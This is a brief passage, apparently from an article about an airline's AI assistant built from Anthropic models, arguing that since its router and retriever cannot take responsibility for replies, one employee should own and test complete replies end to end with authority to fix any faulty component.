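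All the models were from Anthropic, and unlike these agents, the airline's router and retriever can't take responsibility for a reply. But the airline can put one employee in charge of complete replies. That person would test the assistant from the passenger's first message to the final answer, and would need the authority to change any component that caused a mistake.
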